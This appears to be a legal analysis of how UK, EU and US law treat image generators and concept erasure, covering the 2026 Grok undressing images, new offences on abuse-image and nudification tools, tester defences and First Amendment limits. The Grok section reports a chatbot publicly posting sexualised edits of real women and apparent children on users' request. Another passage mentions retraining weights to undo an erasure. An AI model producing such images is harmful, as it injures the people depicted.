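Most image laws punish people for what they do with pictures, but in 2026 British and EU legislators added rules about the systems that make them. Neither set of rules mentions concept erasure. A developer who erases a few gravely harmful combinations before releasing a model's weights does so voluntarily, although erasure may help the developer comply with the rules. In the United States, a law requiring developers to erase something as broad as nudity would probably be unconstitutional.

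### The Grok images of early 2026

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to undress them, often down to a bikini or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 Grok pictures that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's broad definition of "sexualised" included swimwear.

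Erasing nudity from Grok's image generator would not have prevented many of these pictures, because they showed women in bikinis. Erasing bikinis too would have blocked pictures for swimwear catalogues. In January xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The second rule targeted the wrong much more closely, and xAI could apply it within days because it runs Grok on its own servers.

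The British Parliament had made it an offence in 2025 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, but ministers had not brought the offence into force. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's note, the Grok controversy prompted them to act. A minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 15 January, and the offence took effect on 6 February. English law counts a person as in an intimate state even if underwear covers their breasts, buttocks or genitals, so a model with nudity erased could still produce an unlawful picture.

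### Generators made for abuse images

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of an image generator's weights qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years.

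In England and Wales, the new offence covers models adapted to make indecent photographs of children, fakes that look like photographs, or prohibited drawings, apart from images excluded because they belong to classified works. The Scottish version in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* leaves out drawings. Someone who adapted a model purely to draw cartoons of child abuse could therefore commit the new offence in England and Wales but not in Scotland.

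According to the government's factsheet, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* targets people who take an ordinary image generator, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the percentage increase in the factsheet implies only 13 the year before.

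Whether the offence covers a model depends on the words "made or adapted". The developer of a general image generator did not make it to produce abuse images, even if a determined user could get it to produce one. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A court would apply the statute, not the factsheet, but the statute's wording supports the government's reading. A developer therefore commits no offence merely because its model could be misused, even if it has never erased anything from the model.

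The offence is more likely to apply to someone who reverses an erasure. If a developer erases the combination of children and sexual conduct from a model, and a user downloads the weights and retrains the model to restore it so that he can make such pictures, he has adapted a thing for that use. Once in force, the offence will discourage people from undoing an erasure that no law required.

The accused person has to prove any defence. Someone charged with possession can show that they were sent the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possession or supply can show that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Police investigators, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, have their own defences. There is no defence for art, medicine or education. This is stricter than the rules on many images,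 but it is hard to object to because very few artists or doctors could need a generator built to produce child abuse images.

A website where people share models commits no offence by storing a user's file without knowing what it is, provided that it promptly removes the file or blocks access once it finds out. It doesn't have to test every upload, but it can't ignore a credible report.

### Nudification tools

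A nudification tool takes a photograph of a clothed person and produces a realistic nude. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explain that ministers proposed a ban after Baroness Bertin raised the matter with her own amendment. The ban became section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. Unlike the offence on abuse-image generators, section 99 does not cover possession, so having such an app on a phone is not an offence under it.

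The test is whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider that the accused made or supplied the thing for that use. The circumstances presumably include the product's name, advertising and default settings. If one company sold a general illustration program and another used the same weights in an app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph, only the second would probably commit the offence. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Ginzburg*, where it considered the seller's advertising in deciding whether a book was obscene.

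A supplier who falls within the test can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool to make such images without the consent of the person shown. For a hosted service, reasonable steps might include refusing uploaded photographs of strangers, checking finished pictures and closing the accounts of people who keep trying. A developer who publishes weights can't do any of these things after release, so erasure might be one of the few steps available. But the defence requires every reasonable step, and a model with only nudity erased could still make pictures of women in their underwear.

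Consent matters to this defence, but erasure can't take it into account. BreastGAN generates realistic pictures of patients' bare breasts to show how they might look after breast augmentation. On a literal reading of the section, which has no medical exception, a British equivalent could well be a generator of fake intimate images. A clinic that obtained each patient's signed consent and restricted access to its own surgeons would have a good defence. Erasing nudity from the model would also prevent misuse, but the model could then no longer show patients how they might look.

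The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, is ten pages of non-statutory guidance for police on the offence. It is not a compliance manual for developers, who still have to judge which steps a court would consider reasonable.

### Testing a model without committing a crime

Developers normally check an erasure by prompting the model for the erased concept. If an erasure of abuse images has failed, this test produces a picture that is a crime to make or possess. Creţu and colleagues avoided the problem by studying a harmless substitute concept, children wearing glasses, but it may behave differently from the real target.

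Hanson (2025) acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. As a result, they could not tell when their safeguards had failed. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, added that authorities could remove images only after someone had created and shared them.

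The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers could examine whether someone had made or adapted a system to create prohibited material, or whether an ordinary system could be used to create it. The regulations can set conditions and fees for authorisation, allow ministers to withdraw it, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

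The defence can cover many offences, including publishing obscene articles, possessing extreme pornography, creating fake intimate images and the offences concerning abuse images. It does not cover the offence on nudification tools. This omission may matter little, because a tester who only uses such a tool does not supply it, but someone who adapts one for an experiment has less reassurance. Ministers can change the list of offences by regulations.

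The legal power to test models does more to improve safeguards than a duty to erase concepts would. Without testing, a developer could nominally meet such a duty by running any erasure method, and nobody could lawfully check whether the model still made abuse images. Testing could also show that a narrow erasure works well enough to make a broader one unnecessary.

The parts of the British scheme take effect at different times. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the testing power began automatically two months after the Act passed, while the offence on abuse-image generators needs a separate order from ministers. Scotland and Northern Ireland need their own orders.

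| Provision | Maximum sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | Not a rule about generators | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Making or supplying a nudification tool | 3 years | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an abuse-image generator | 5 years | Not in force by late August 2026 |
| Defence for authorised testers | Not an offence | Power in force since 29 June 2026; the defence itself needs regulations |

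### A caption that changes the offence

One of the same Act's new offences about pornographic images shows how far Parliament still relies on context. It will make it a crime to possess or publish realistic pornography that shows sex between close relatives or people pretending to be close relatives. A court must ask what a reasonable person would think after looking at the image and "taking into account any sound or information associated with the image".

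A picture of two adults in a bedroom might be lawful until someone adds a title describing them as brother and sister. If the claim is believable, possessing the picture with that title becomes unlawful. Erasing a concept from an image generator could not remove the unlawful version and keep the lawful one, because the picture is the same in both.

By contrast, a companion offence covers realistic pornography in which one person strangles or suffocates another. The act is visible in the image, so an engineer could at least try to erase it from a model. Parliament still kept the 2008 Act's exclusion for classified films and its defence of having a legitimate reason. Neither offence had come into force by the summer of 2026.

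### Two routes to liability in the European Union

In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X over the Grok images under the EU's law on online platforms. The affair also changed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify parts of the Act and delay others did not include a ban on generating intimate images, but members of the European Parliament and national governments added one after the affair. Since 2 December 2026, the resulting Regulation 2026/1744 has prohibited AI practices involving child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent.

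A provider, meaning a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, can break the rules in either of two ways:

- **Intended purpose.** The provider offers a system whose purpose is to generate the prohibited images. A nudification app is the obvious example.
- **Missing safeguards.** The system has some other purpose, but it is foreseeable that it will generate such images, people can reproduce that result, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures.

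The EU rule's route based on purpose resembles the British offences. Its route based on safeguards goes further, because the developer of a general-purpose image generator can break the rule through carelessness, without wanting anyone to misuse the model. The same developer would probably not commit the British offence on abuse-image generators.

The requirement that people can reproduce the result should protect providers from liability for a one-off image. A regulator would presumably have to show that similar prompts or uploads produce prohibited images again. This would have been easy to show for Grok, since thousands of people were getting the same kind of image from similar requests. It would be much harder for a model that produces an abuse image once in ten million attempts, in response to a prompt full of nonsense characters.

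Deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, face a narrower rule about what they use the system for. A hospital that buys an image generator with weak safeguards does not break the rule by owning it or by making anatomical drawings with it. The AI Act does not treat someone as a deployer if their use is personal and not professional, so national criminal law would have to cover a man who makes a fake of his colleague for his own amusement. A 2024 directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to criminalise publishing some kinds of realistic sexual fakes without consent.

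### Which safety measures are reasonable and adequate?

The regulation does not require providers to erase anything. Erasure is one possible measure, alongside filtering the training data, checking prompts and uploads, and examining generated images. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's prohibited practices predate the new bans, so they don't establish which measures are enough for an image generator.

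If "adequate" refers to how well a measure prevents the prohibited images, it favours methods that work even when users try to defeat them. But "reasonable" leaves room to consider a measure's drawbacks, including what lawful users lose. On that reading, a hosted service that refuses to undress photographs of real people but still draws the charity's diagram should comply, as long as its checks work. A ban that applies only when the person shown has not consented would be a strange basis for requiring a provider to erase nudity from its model.

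The same reasoning leads to a stricter answer for child abuse images, because consent is irrelevant and almost no lawful user loses anything from erasure. A provider that knows how to erase the combination of children and sexual conduct from its model, but relies only on a keyword filter, would struggle to argue that this safeguard is adequate.

Open weights are the hardest case. The AI Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from its rules on prohibited practices. Those prohibitions apply to AI systems, however, and under the Act's recitals a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A developer who publishes only weights may therefore argue that the company that builds an app from them is responsible. If that argument fails, the developer needs safeguards built into the weights, which leaves filtering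 the training data and erasure. EU law comes closest to requiring erasure in practice in this situation.

A cautious provider may also erase all nudity from its model, even though the EU's legislators banned something much narrower. Breaking one of the AI Act's prohibitions can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but no regulator fines a provider because its model can't draw a breast examination. Guidance on acceptable safeguards for medical and artistic images would help more than another general warning about misuse.

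### American developers may erase what they like

British judges can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but they can't strike it down. In a memorandum to Parliament, the Home Office and Ministry of Justice (2026) considered whether the ban on nudification tools is compatible with the Convention. American judges can strike down a statute that violates the First Amendment, so a legal duty to erase concepts from image generators would face a much harder test in the United States.

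No such test applies to a developer's own choices, because the First Amendment restricts only governments. The Supreme Court held in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that a private company does not become part of the government merely by hosting other people's speech. An artist whose image generator stops producing nudes can complain, switch to a competitor or perhaps sue for breach of contract, but has no First Amendment claim against the company.

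A developer may have a constitutional right to erase concepts from its model. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media company expresses itself when it decides which posts to include in a feed. A developer could argue that deciding what a model will draw is a similar editorial choice. If so, a state law requiring developers to keep nudity in their models so that art teachers could use them would raise First Amendment problems.

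The legal position changes if officials are behind the choice. In the late 1950s, a Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited them. One distributor, Max Silverstein, stopped selling the listed books and returned his unsold copies. The commission had no power to ban a book, and its lawyers argued that it had only given advice.

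In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court rejected Rhode Island's argument that a state commission was only giving advice when it sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles. Justice Brennan wrote that the lists were an informal system of prior restraint, meaning censorship that stops speech before a court has found it unlawful, and that any such system carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity. The Court unanimously reaffirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them. A senator can publicly urge developers to erase nudity from their models, but a regulator who hinted that doing so would end an unrelated investigation would be much more likely to violate the First Amendment.

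Officials can still demand that a company stop breaking the law. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over the Grok images in January 2026. A demand limited to unlawful images differs from the pressure the Supreme Court condemned in *Bantam Books*, because that pressure mostly targeted books that adults had a right to buy.

### A legal duty to erase

No federal statute requires developers to erase concepts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to publishers and platforms and places no duty on developers. A stricter federal law might require every image generator sold in the United States to have nudity erased.

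Courts would probably strike down such a law as overbroad, because it would suppress far more lawful nudes than unlawful ones. Adding a purpose exception might not save it. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down a ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty, even though the statute exempted works with serious artistic, educational or other value. The majority thought the ban could still cover ordinary hunting videos, many of which have no serious value but remain protected speech.

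In *Stevens*, the government proposed that courts weigh the value of a type of speech against its harm to society to decide whether it is protected. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "startling and dangerous". The test closely resembles the comparison of H and V that can justify a developer's decision to block a group of requests. A private company may reason this way about its own product, but Congress can't use the same reasoning to remove protection from lawful pictures.

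Prior restraint is another problem. Maryland convicted Ronald Freedman of showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors, though the state conceded that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction and set conditions for any film licensing system. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly.

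A duty to erase would satisfy none of these conditions. No official would view a particular picture, as Maryland's censors viewed films, or go to court over it. No judge would see it either, and the restraint would last as long as people used the model.

Supporters of a mandate can reasonably reply that erasure is not a licensing system, because users remain free to draw, photograph or publish a nude without asking anyone, and no official reviews any particular work. On this view, the law would regulate product design, like a rule about car brakes. They could also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which treated age checks as only an incidental burden on adults.

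The comparison with brakes fails because a brake works the same way wherever the driver is going, while this mandate would single out pictures by what they show. *Paxton* also offers little support, because adults in Texas can still see the material. The argument that *Freedman* does not apply is stronger, and a judge might well accept it, but the mandate would still have to survive the overbreadth objection.

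A narrower law requiring developers to erase only photorealistic depictions of children in sexual acts would have a better chance of surviving in court. It would still suppress some non-obscene pictures of fictional children, which *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* protects, but a court might not consider the amount of protected speech substantial enough to strike the law down. A law against supplying tools designed to undress identifiable people in images without their consent would be easier still to defend, because it would regulate what the supplier did rather than everything a general model can draw.

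### Are weights or pictures speech?

A developer who challenged a mandate might argue that the weights themselves are speech. Federal appeals courts have accepted this argument for some computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, since nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading several billion numbers. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and the developer can say that this is also an exchange of ideas.

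Even if a court agreed that an image generator is speech, it might still uphold restrictions on it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The government could make the same argument about an image generator. But an image generator makes pictures, and the government would be objecting to what those pictures show, so regulating its function would mean regulating content.

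It is also unsettled whether the pictures are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case brought by a mother after her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. Those who share the judge's doubts point out that a model has no opinions to express. The case is easier when a charity requests a picture, selects it and prints it in a leaflet, because the charity is the speaker and the generator is its instrument, as a camera would be. Readers also have an interest in receiving the picture, and *Stanley v. Georgia* recognised such an interest even for obscene films. The constitutional objection to erasing nudity by law therefore does not depend on whether a model's weights are speech.

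American legislators might copy the EU and require reasonable safety measures instead of erasure. This would leave developers free to take context into account, but it could also lead them to suppress too much. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The justices expected booksellers to respond by selling only books they had inspected, which would keep some lawful books from the public. A developer can't inspect every picture a model might make. A law that punished developers only for knowingly ignoring a reproducible failure would give them less reason to erase related but lawful content.
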